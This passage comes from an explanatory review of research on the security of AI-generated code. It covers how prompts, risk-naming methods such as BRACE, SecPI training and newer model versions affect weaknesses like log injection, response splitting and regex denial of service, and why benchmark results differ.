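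The models still detected 70 of these 89 flaws when asked to review the code. This suggests that they had learned about the weaknesses but did not apply what they had learned when writing code. However, the review included only flawed programs, so a model that labelled every program vulnerable would have scored 100%. Detecting a flaw in a finished program may also be easier than avoiding it while writing.

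### Cryptography prompts that warn about one flaw

Manolov and colleagues wrote three versions of each of the 150 Python tasks in CIPHER. The neutral version asks for production-ready code without security guidance. The secure version lists good practices and forbids known mistakes, and the insecure version gives plausible but bad advice, such as turning off certificate checks for compatibility. Seven models each wrote five programs for every version.

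Across all the models, 74.2% of the programs were vulnerable with neutral prompts and 71.7% with prompts asking for secure code. Prompts giving bad advice raised the rate only to 76.9%. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved most when asked for secure code, with its rate falling from 85.7% to 78.5%, while GPT-5.1 Codex and CodeLlama did very slightly worse.

How the team counted flaws explains part of this. They counted a program as vulnerable if it contained any of 58 types of flaw, but built each task around one. Suppose 20% of programs contain the flaw that a prompt warns about and 70% contain some other flaw, independently of the first. Then $1 - 0.8 \times 0.3$, or 76%, are vulnerable. If the warning eliminates the first flaw completely, 70% are still vulnerable, so even a perfectly effective warning lowers the rate by only 6 percentage points.

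Manolov and colleagues report that prompts asking for secure code often removed the flaw they targeted but left others, such as encryption that can't detect whether someone has altered the message. They used GPT-4o to judge the programs, and its verdicts were about 86% accurate in a human audit of 210 programs.

*Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces* (2026) found a similar pattern in a wider range of Python code. As the prompts put more emphasis on security, code injection fell from 10.1% to 4.1% of the weaknesses found in GPT-4o's programs, while command injection and unsafe loading of data remained common. These percentages are shares of all the weaknesses found, so they don't show whether the total fell.

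### A paragraph of requirements for whole applications

Detailed instructions have worked better when models build complete applications. In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) had two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, build web applications from 100 specifications. Each agent built every application twice, once from the plain specification and once with an added paragraph of security requirements, including parameterised queries, strong password hashing and safe cookie settings.

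Scanners reported 35% fewer problems per application when the prompt included the paragraph, and the effect was similar for both agents. Serious problems in the applications' own code fell from 103 to 54. Most of the overall reduction was in problems with settings, such as missing security headers, which a model can fix once for a whole application. Tests of single functions, like those in CIPHER, don't measure these problems.

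The paragraph also made the agents add features. Of 38 comparable applications that didn't need user accounts, 36 included a login or session package with the paragraph and 17 without it. The average number of outside packages that each application directly relied on roughly doubled, and the number of serious known vulnerabilities in such packages rose from 198 to 344. Andročec attributes the rise in vulnerabilities to the agents' choice of packages, because a few packages accounted for most of it and safer alternatives would have met the same requirements. The scanners' reports are not confirmed vulnerabilities, but the study shows that a request for security can also change which features an application has and which packages it relies on.

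*Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios* (2026) also reports that security-aware prompts reduced vulnerability rates by 37% to 45%, depending on the model. The prompts worked least well where the function the user wanted conflicted with secure practice.

### Naming the risk for each task

A developer needs to know a good deal about security to list the right requirements. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* describes BRACE, a method that gets the list from another model. This selector model first reads the task and names a few weaknesses from the CWE catalogue that could arise. Software checks that the catalogue contains them and looks up their official descriptions and remedies. The model that writes the code then receives this material along with the original task.

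The main test used CyberNative, a public collection of programming tasks with secure and insecure answers. On average, four small open models wrote safe code 33.9% of the time when the prompt only asked for secure code, and 91.2% of the time with BRACE. The team also tested commercial models and used two benchmarks that run the generated code.

| Test | No instruction | General request | Named risks |
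|---|---|---|---|
| CyberNative, four small open models: safe | not reported | 33.9% | 91.2% |
| CyberNative, six commercial models: safe | 21.8% | 84.3% | 95.4% |
| CWEval, six open models: works and secure in at least one of 10 attempts | 49.7% | 61.9% | 69.6% |
| BaxBench, Gemma-4-31B: works and secure in one attempt | 33.8% | 37.3% | 42.2% |

Some of the CyberNative prompts ask for unsafe functions outright, so low scores without guidance partly measure how closely a model follows instructions. One prompt asks for a C++ program that uses `strcpy`, which doesn't check lengths, to copy a 21-character sentence into an array with room for 10. A model that follows this prompt exactly will write a memory error, even if it can write memory-safe code. Such prompts probably also explain why a general request for secure code helped the commercial models so much, since that request justified departing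 from the other instructions.

The CyberNative scores also don't measure whether the programs worked as intended. With BRACE, the answer to the `strcpy` task copied only as much as would fit, so the program would print "This is a" instead of the whole sentence. A small language model trained on the same collection classified the programs as safe or unsafe. It was right about 83.8% of 142 generated programs that the team had labelled by hand.

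In tests of both function and security, naming the risks beat a general request for secure code by 8 percentage points on CWEval and 5 on BaxBench. These gains are more realistic than the 57 points on CyberNative. On BaxBench, the share of applications that worked fell from 64.6% with a general request to 62.0% with BRACE, but the share that both worked and were secure rose.

### Whether the cue supplies the knowledge

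The BRACE team argue that the models already know how to write secure code but need a specific cue to use that knowledge. Two of their experiments on CyberNative support this view. When they replaced the selected weaknesses with random ones from the catalogue, the share of safe code fell from 91.2% to 44.2%, so security vocabulary alone does not explain the higher figure. When they gave the models only the numbers and names of the right weaknesses, without descriptions or remedies, the share was still 88.0%, so the models must have supplied most of the remedies themselves.

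The name of a catalogue entry can almost state the fix, though. For example, "Buffer Copy without Checking Size of Input" implies that the programmer should check the input's size before copying it.

The cue also identifies the relevant weakness, which small models are poor at doing themselves. On the CWEval tasks, the four small models named the right weakness among their first three guesses 9% to 33% of the time. Gemma-4-31B, the larger model that BRACE used as its selector, did so 58% of the time. When the small models wrote a draft, looked for its flaws and repaired it without outside help, 54.9% of their final programs on CyberNative were safe, compared with 33.9% after a general request. That is still far below the result with a larger model's diagnosis.

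Yan, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws*, asked each model to list five weaknesses that might arise in a task, then gave the list back to the same model and asked for code that avoided them. Across 1,071 Python tasks, each designed to test for a particular weakness, the share of GPT-4o's programs containing that weakness fell from 15.0% to 2.6%. GPT-4o's only information about security came from its own list, so this is good evidence that it had the knowledge and was not applying it.

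The gain was largest when the list included the right weakness. GPT-4o listed it for 765 of the tasks, and its vulnerability rate on those fell from 14.0% to 0.4%, compared with a fall from 17.6% to 8.2% on the other 306. CodeLlama-7B listed the right weakness for only 270 tasks, and its overall rate stayed at 9.8%. On a smaller benchmark, GPT-3.5-turbo's rate rose from 12.4% to 22.3% when it used its own lists. Yan and colleagues measured these rates with CodeQL, which can miss many flaws, but missed flaws are unlikely to explain such a large difference between tasks for the same model.

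Asking for secure code and naming the weakness to avoid doesn't always work. *SecureForge* (Einstein, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on 250 ordinary-looking requests of kinds that had previously led to insecure code. Even with such prompts, the models produced code with detectable weaknesses 23% of the time. Some of these may be false alarms, because the study used Semgrep both to choose the tasks and to check the code, a combination that produced many false alarms in Lunghi and colleagues' tests. In *Broken by Default*, warning models about the specific risk did not change the memory allocation results.

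Both explanations therefore seem partly right. To write secure code, a model has to be able to identify the risk in a task and avoid it. GPT-4o could often do both, but did so much more reliably when it had to write down the risks first. The small models could often apply the remedy but not identify which risk applied, so the cue supplied the information they lacked.

### SecPI and security reasoning without a prompt

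If a model can identify the risks when asked, its developers can train it to do so without being asked. Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026) did this in *SecPI* with reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. They selected 1,327 security-relevant tasks from a general collection of Python problems. They had a larger model, DeepSeek R1, solve these with a prompt that told it to list possible weaknesses, consider whether each applied, draft the code and then revise it. They then trained smaller models to produce the same reasoning and code from the task alone.

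The results for QwQ 32B on CWEval show how this compares with asking:

| QwQ 32B | Works and secure | Secure share of working programs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 48.2% | 57.5% |
| General request for secure code | 54.1% | 66.1% |
| Structured security prompt | 60.7% | 77.6% |
| After SecPI, ordinary prompt | 62.2% | 87.5% |

The training worked slightly better than the prompt it was based on, and developers no longer had to remember to use that prompt. The three other models gained 7 to 8 percentage points in programs that were both working and secure. On BaxBench, QwQ 32B improved from 18.4% to 22.0% after the team first trained it on the benchmark's format. The training cost less than $100. QwQ 32B's score on general programming problems fell from 59.4% to 52.6%. The smallest of the other models also lost 7 points on those problems, while the other two improved slightly.

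SecPI's effects seem to carry over to new languages and weaknesses better than SafeCoder's. After training only on Python tasks, all four models wrote working, secure code more often in the other languages in CWEval. QwQ 32B also improved on memory weaknesses after training only on injection weaknesses, and on injection weaknesses after training only on memory weaknesses. The size of these improvements is unclear because the published table contains an impossible result: the percentage of all programs that were both working and secure is higher than the percentage of working programs that were secure. The two rows may have been swapped.

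Other experiments in the study help to separate habit from knowledge. Training QwQ 32B on reasoning it had written itself with the structured prompt raised its share of working, secure code by 8.6 points, compared with 14.0 when DeepSeek R1 was the teacher, so more than half the gain was possible without a stronger model's knowledge. Training on DeepSeek R1's answers to tasks with no obvious security risk raised the share by 7.6 points.

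Wang and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the teacher exactly which weakness each task involved. This prompt worked better than any other when given to the untrained model. However, it worked much worse than the structured prompt for generating training examples, because the teacher skipped the analysis and so gave the student no examples of how to find the risk.

### What tuned models can show about pretraining

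None of these experiments can show at what stage of training a model learned to write secure code. A tuned model that avoids SQL injection after a hint may have learned parameterised queries from public code, from its instruction examples or from training aimed at security. Commercial developers disclose too little about their training to rule any of these out.

Many open models probably learn to write secure code mainly during pretraining. Xu and colleagues estimate that very few examples in a standard instruction-tuning set involve a known weakness, so the set is unlikely to teach dozens of remedies in several languages. This argument is weaker for recent models, whose developers may use much larger sets of generated examples. SVEN provides more direct evidence that a base model already has this ability, because it used a small learned prefix to get secure code from one.

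Instruction tuning also affects how well a cue works. A base model has not been trained to carry out requests, so it could be capable of writing the fix but not do so when cued. Researchers could test this by putting a comment that names the relevant weakness above an unfinished function, and comparing the results with those for a comment that names an irrelevant weakness. Repeating this comparison on a base model and its instruction-tuned version would show how much of the response to such cues comes from tuning.

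## How secure the code of tuned models is in 2026

The models most people use have gone through instruction tuning, reinforcement learning and any security training their developers added. If this training made models write secure code by default, the patterns learned in pretraining would matter much less. To measure how close models are to that point, two teams have run the same benchmark on successive versions of each model family, and the security company Veracode has tested new models several times since July 2025. All three used ordinary requests that did not mention security.

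### Seven families over three versions

In the largest of these studies, published in October 2026, Santos de Moura and colleagues tested 32 models from Google, OpenAI and five developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They tested three successive versions of each developer's flagship model, and smaller and cheaper models where available.

The tasks came from the *CWEval* (2025) benchmark and cover 31 types of weakness. Each model received the start of a source file, with a function's name and inputs, a comment describing what the function should do, and the libraries it may use. The model then wrote the function's body, which the team checked with functional tests and dynamic security tests. Each model wrote 100 programs per task, for a total of 380,800 programs across all models.

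In every family, the newest flagship wrote more code that both worked and was secure than the oldest one, but none closed the gap between functionality and security. On a single attempt, between 13% (GPT-5.6 Sol) and 28% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of the newest flagships' programs worked but were insecure.

| Oldest and newest flagship | Change in gap, one attempt | Change in gap, 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
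| GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.175 | −0.148 |
| DeepSeek V3 to V4 Pro | −0.094 | −0.160 |
| MiniMax M2.1 to M3 | −0.056 | −0.085 |
| Qwen 3 to Qwen 3.5 | −0.050 | Not significant |
| GLM 4.5 to GLM 5.2 | −0.046 | −0.077 |
| Kimi K2 to K2.7 Code | −0.037 | Not significant |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro | Not significant | −0.107 |

Google's models improved more than the gap suggests. The share of programs that worked rose from 69% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 94% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the gap stayed at about 0.3. The share of all programs that were both working and secure therefore rose from about 38% to 66%, and the share of working programs that were insecure fell from about 44% to 30%. By this last measure, Gemini became safer in proportion to its capability although the gap hardly narrowed, whereas Santos de Moura and colleagues write that this happens only when the gap narrows.

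At 50 attempts, the gap is the share of tasks for which a model wrote at least one working program but no secure one. It widened significantly in the middle versions of Qwen, GLM and Kimi, by 0.036 to 0.074, then narrowed again at least partly. The middle versions apparently no longer wrote any secure solution to some tasks, although a single attempt was about as likely to be secure as before. A developer who upgraded to one of them could have lost security without noticing.

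In 13 of 22 comparisons between a flagship and a smaller, cheaper model from the same family, the gap did not differ significantly. In eight of the other nine, the smaller model had the wider gap. The exception was Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had a narrower gap than Gemini 3.1 Pro at one attempt.

Most of these models came out after the benchmark, so some may have been trained on its tasks, and the improvement may therefore be smaller than it looks. The tasks also ask only for single functions, which are easier to write than code for a real project. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on a study by Ilya Kabanov that included tasks set in open-source projects with a history of real vulnerabilities. The four models tested, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, solved 83% to 95% of 200 tasks, but only 24% to 36% of their answers both worked and avoided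 the targeted flaw. Checkmarx, which sells security tools, paid for the study but says it did not design the tests.

### Log injection and response splitting

Two weaknesses remained in nearly every model that Santos de Moura and colleagues tested. One is log injection. Programs usually record events in a log file, one per line. If a program writes a visitor's text to the log unchanged, a visitor who includes a line break can create a false entry, which an investigator may later take for a real one. A typical line from the study is

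`f"[{timestamp}] Received: {msg}"`

where `msg` is the visitor's text.

The other is HTTP response splitting. A web server's reply begins with header lines, separated by line breaks, and the page follows. If a visitor's text goes into a header with its line breaks intact, the visitor can add headers or replace the page. Models often checked carefully that a header had the right type but inserted its value without removing the line breaks.

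For both weaknesses, nearly all the working programs were insecure, in every model family and all five programming languages. OpenAI's models were a partial exception for response splitting. GPT-5 avoided it in more than half of its working programs, but GPT-5.6 Sol lost some of that improvement.

In *Smarter, but Not Safer*, Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues found the same two weaknesses in the GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama families, and they blame insecure habits in the training data. This is a reasonable guess, because the models come from separate companies but probably all trained on much of the same public code, and most programmers write messages to a log without cleaning them. Programmers also have a good reason not to remove line breaks from header values, since widely used web software such as Django and Node.js rejects values that contain them.

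But neither team counted how often public code removes line breaks, and the failures could have other causes. The shortest program that does what the comment asks doesn't remove them, so a model could leave out that step without having copied the omission. Later training that rewards code only for working may also reinforce the habit, and all the models' developers could have independently made the mistake of training this way.

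Lack of ability is a less likely explanation, at least for the stronger models. The secure version differs from the insecure one by a single step, and GPT-5 often included that step for headers. Santos de Moura and colleagues suggest adding examples of both weaknesses to security tuning data. That might well work, since SafeCoder greatly improved security for the weaknesses covered by its own training examples. However, other teams found that its code often stopped working.

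### Weaknesses that came back

Some weaknesses became more common in newer models. One is uncontrolled resource consumption, in which a small input can keep a program busy for a very long time. It increased in the flagship models of Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek for the same reason. On one task, the older models searched a text for the user's exact words, while the newest models treated those words as a regular expression, a short formula describing a pattern of text.

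Many programs that match regular expressions try one possibility after another. A user can write a pattern that lets the program divide a run of $n$ identical letters into groups in any of $2^{n-1}$ ways. If the match fails at the end of the run, the program may try them all. For 30 letters that is about 537 million attempts, and each extra letter doubles the number. The user supplies both the pattern and the text, so nothing prevents this.

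A search that accepts patterns is more useful than one that doesn't, so these models' code may have become less secure because it attempts more. Cannavale and colleagues similarly attribute an increase in out-of-bounds reads, in which a program reads memory beyond the end of an array, to more elaborate handling of memory in C and C++. On the relevant tasks, none of the working programs from GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3.5 Sonnet had this flaw, but all of those from GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. However, CWEval tests for several weaknesses with only one or two tasks each, so a jump from none to all may reflect a single change in how the models write code.

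Other declines in security have no clear explanation. Integer overflow was almost absent from Gemini 2.5 Pro's code, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate among the newest models. GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's smaller model, wrote less secure code than GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 weaknesses that Santos de Moura and colleagues examined most closely.

Qwen 3 Coder, which Alibaba specialised for programming, was clearly the least secure of the three Qwen flagships on six of those 16 weaknesses. Its successor, Qwen 3.5, recovered on all six. Training to write working code could explain Qwen 3 Coder's weaker results, but it was also the only one of the three that did not reason before answering, which could explain them equally well. Kimi K2.7 Code, another specialised model, had a narrower gap than the general model the team compared it with. In Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), coding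 models passed security checks 51% of the time and general models 52%, while reasoning models passed 56% of the time and others 51%.

### Signature checks in Go and Python

The same model can be careful in one language and careless in another. The clearest example in Santos de Moura and colleagues' data involves signed tokens, which a website gives to users when they log in and checks on later visits. One common way to sign a message $m$ uses a secret key $K$:

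$$s = \text{HMAC}_K(m)$$

Nobody can produce a valid signature $s$ for a changed message without $K$. HMAC can use different hash functions, and the token includes the name of the algorithm that signed it. Careful programmers choose in advance which algorithm their program will accept instead of relying on the one named in the token.

Across all 32 models, 73% of the working Go programs for this weakness were insecure, compared with 71% in C and 4% in Python. The insecure programs that the team inspected checked the signature with the key but accepted any version of HMAC. This flaw is probably fairly mild, because an attacker would still need the key to forge a token.

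The Python library will not decode a token unless the programmer lists the permitted algorithms. Nearly every Python program therefore included

`algorithms=["HS256"]`

which names one version of HMAC. The programs in Go, C and JavaScript worked without such a restriction, and usually had none.

If the models had applied a general principle about signatures, they should have restricted the algorithm in Go as well. A simpler explanation is that they learned how people call each library. Python code that uses the current library must list the algorithms to work, so a model that copies working code will list them too, whether or not it has learned why they matter. In the invented password example, the equivalent would be a hashing library that did not allow `md5` for passwords. New code would then contain only the secure choice, and nobody would have to filter the training data.

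The measure slightly exaggerates the difference. The insecure share counts only working programs, so it would exclude a Python program that left out the algorithms argument, because that program would fail the functional test. But the team found the argument in almost every Python program it inspected, so the models learned to write it.

Other weaknesses follow a similar pattern:

- In Python, 80% of working programs that loaded outside data were insecure, mostly because they used an unsafe YAML loader that the prompt had imported. The rest called `yaml.safe_load` and were always secure. In JavaScript, where the loader is safe by default, none were insecure.
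- To evaluate an expression typed by a user, Python programs usually parsed it first. JavaScript has no parser for expressions in its standard library, and its programs mostly ran the user's text as code.
- Gemini 3.7 Flash almost always prevented cross-site scripting in Go and Python, where cleaning the text takes a single call. In C, where it would have had to write the cleaning function itself, all its working programs were insecure.

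C was the least secure of the five languages for 27 of the 32 models. Santos de Moura and colleagues conclude that models follow "the shortest path that the language or the prompt offers". Copilot showed much the same tendency in 2021, when importing `bcrypt` made its password code far more secure, and five more years of training have not removed it.

The models did not always use the simplest approach, though. When a task involved unpacking an archive in Go, they had neither a ready-made function to call nor an example in the prompt to copy, and most of the programs included their own check that files stayed inside the intended folder. In C and C++, the prompt contained an example without a check, and the models copied it. They could evidently write the check but left it out when a convenient alternative was available.

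This gives library designers a way to improve generated code without changing the models. They can make the secure call the default, or prevent the library from running until the programmer has made the security decision. A developer can do something similar by importing a safe function at the top of the file. Neither approach will help much with weaknesses in an application's design rather than in its library calls.

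### An earlier study of the same benchmark

Cannavale and colleagues tested 12 models on CWEval before Santos de Moura's team did, and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They used four versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama, with 10 programs per task instead of 100, and focused on whether at least one of the 10 succeeded.

| Newest model | Working and secure in at least one of 10 attempts | Gap | Change in gap since the oldest version |
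|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81.5% | 0.10 | −0.216 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 0.177 | −0.129 |
| Llama 4 Scout | about 64% | 0.252 | Not significant |

These results don't support the claim that GPT and Claude became smarter but not safer. Cannavale and colleagues call the narrowing of the gap "marginal" and put it at about 0.05, but that figure comes from the first upgrade in each family. Between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.2, the gap at a single attempt fell from 0.360 to 0.144, more than four times as much. Santos de Moura and colleagues found a similar fall, from 0.30 to 0.13, for OpenAI's newer models.

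On path traversal and cross-site scripting, nearly all the working programs from every Llama version were insecure, while GPT-5.2 avoided both weaknesses on most or all tasks. Cannavale and colleagues took this as a sign that open-weight models lag behind in security. They tested only one open-weight family, so they could not tell whether the cause was openness or something specific to Llama. The last Llama model was also a smaller variant, chosen partly because their computers could not run the largest.

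In the later study, which included five open-weight families, the contrast between open and closed models mostly disappears. DeepSeek's gap narrowed about as much as OpenAI's at 50 attempts, and the closed model Gemini 3.1 Pro had a gap almost as wide as Llama 4 Scout's at a single attempt. Signature checking was the only area where all the closed families improved and none of the open ones improved comparably.

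### Why Veracode's results look flatter

Veracode has reported much less progress. It uses 80 tasks, five for each combination of four weaknesses and four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python). For each task, a model fills in the missing part of a function, and Veracode's own static analysis product checks the result. The average pass rate was 55% in the first report, in July 2025, about the same in Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), and 56% in July 2026.

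Veracode's October 2026 update was more positive, reporting an average of 62% across the newest models and a "record" 73% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol (Veracode, 2026). The record is about one percentage point above the 72% reported for GPT-5 Mini a year earlier (Veracode, 2025), and a single task is worth 1.25 points.

The choice of weaknesses explains much of the flatness. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, compares the pass rates for each weakness in the last two reports:

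| Weakness | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 12% | 12.6% |

Each of the four weaknesses counts for a quarter of the score. If models solved every cryptography and SQL task, the July average would rise by only about 8 points. Log injection is one of the two weaknesses that hardly any model avoids in CWEval either, but CWEval tests for 31 weaknesses rather than four.

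The way Veracode calculates its averages may also hide progress. Vonk noticed that the four rates for October average only 50.4%, well below the headline figure of 62%, and could not explain the difference. It is probably due to older models. In the July report, the headline figure of 56% is the average of the 11 newest models, but general models averaged 52% and coding models 51%. Two groups with those averages can't combine to make 56%, so the breakdowns must include older models, probably most of the more than 100 that Veracode has tested.

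If so, the rates in the table would change little even if the newest models were much better. If the October figures combine 100 earlier models with 18 new ones, for example, the new models would have to pass about 33% of the time to raise the cross-site scripting average from 15.4% to 18%. On log injection, the same calculation puts their pass rate below 15%, so the lack of progress there seems real.

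Veracode also doesn't test whether the code works, so a model that gets better only at writing working programs gains on CWEval's combined score but not on Veracode's. Static analysis can misjudge code, but Veracode says it chose weaknesses that its tool detects very accurately. It also says that a manual check of some programs found very few that avoided a flaw by leaving out the requested function.

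Veracode attributes the low scores on log injection and cross-site scripting to an "architectural limitation". It argues that whether text needs cleaning depends on where it came from, which a single function doesn't show. The argument is somewhat persuasive, but a model can clean text regardless of its source, as a cautious programmer would. In CWEval, where models are also given only one function, GPT-5.6 Sol's working programs contained no cross-site scripting. Veracode also has a commercial interest in concluding that models can't avoid these flaws, because it sells tools that find them in finished code.

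### What the developers have not disclosed

None of these studies included the newer Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2. Testing them would show how much the problem has shrunk since, but not which stage of training was responsible, because a new version usually differs from the last in pretraining data, size, tuning and often its use of reasoning. Santos de Moura and colleagues chose not to control for these differences because developers who upgrade get all of them at once.

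Size alone doesn't explain the improvement. The gap at 50 attempts is 0.114 smaller for DeepSeek V3.2 than for V3, although both models have the same number of parameters. The cause could be further pretraining, different tuning or a change in the model's design.

Reasoning probably helps but isn't the whole explanation either. According to MSP Channel's *Why LLMs are plateauing*, the reasoning versions of GPT-5 passed at least 70% of Veracode's tests, while GPT-5-chat, which doesn't reason, passed 52%. But Cannavale and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off, and its gap of 0.144 at one attempt was nearly as small as GPT-5.6 Sol's. MSP Channel guessed that OpenAI's tuning examples include secure code, but OpenAI has not published them.

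It is also unclear whether the remaining weaknesses come from pretraining or tuning. Nearly all models write logs insecurely. They may have learned to do so in pretraining, with no developer's tuning correcting it, or tuning for working code may have strengthened a habit that was weaker in the base models. Researchers could find out by running CWEval on the base versions of open-weight models, which can handle its prompts because they are unfinished source files. Li and colleagues ran the benchmark on the base versions of CodeLlama-7B and Mistral-7B, but both are years older than the models compared here.
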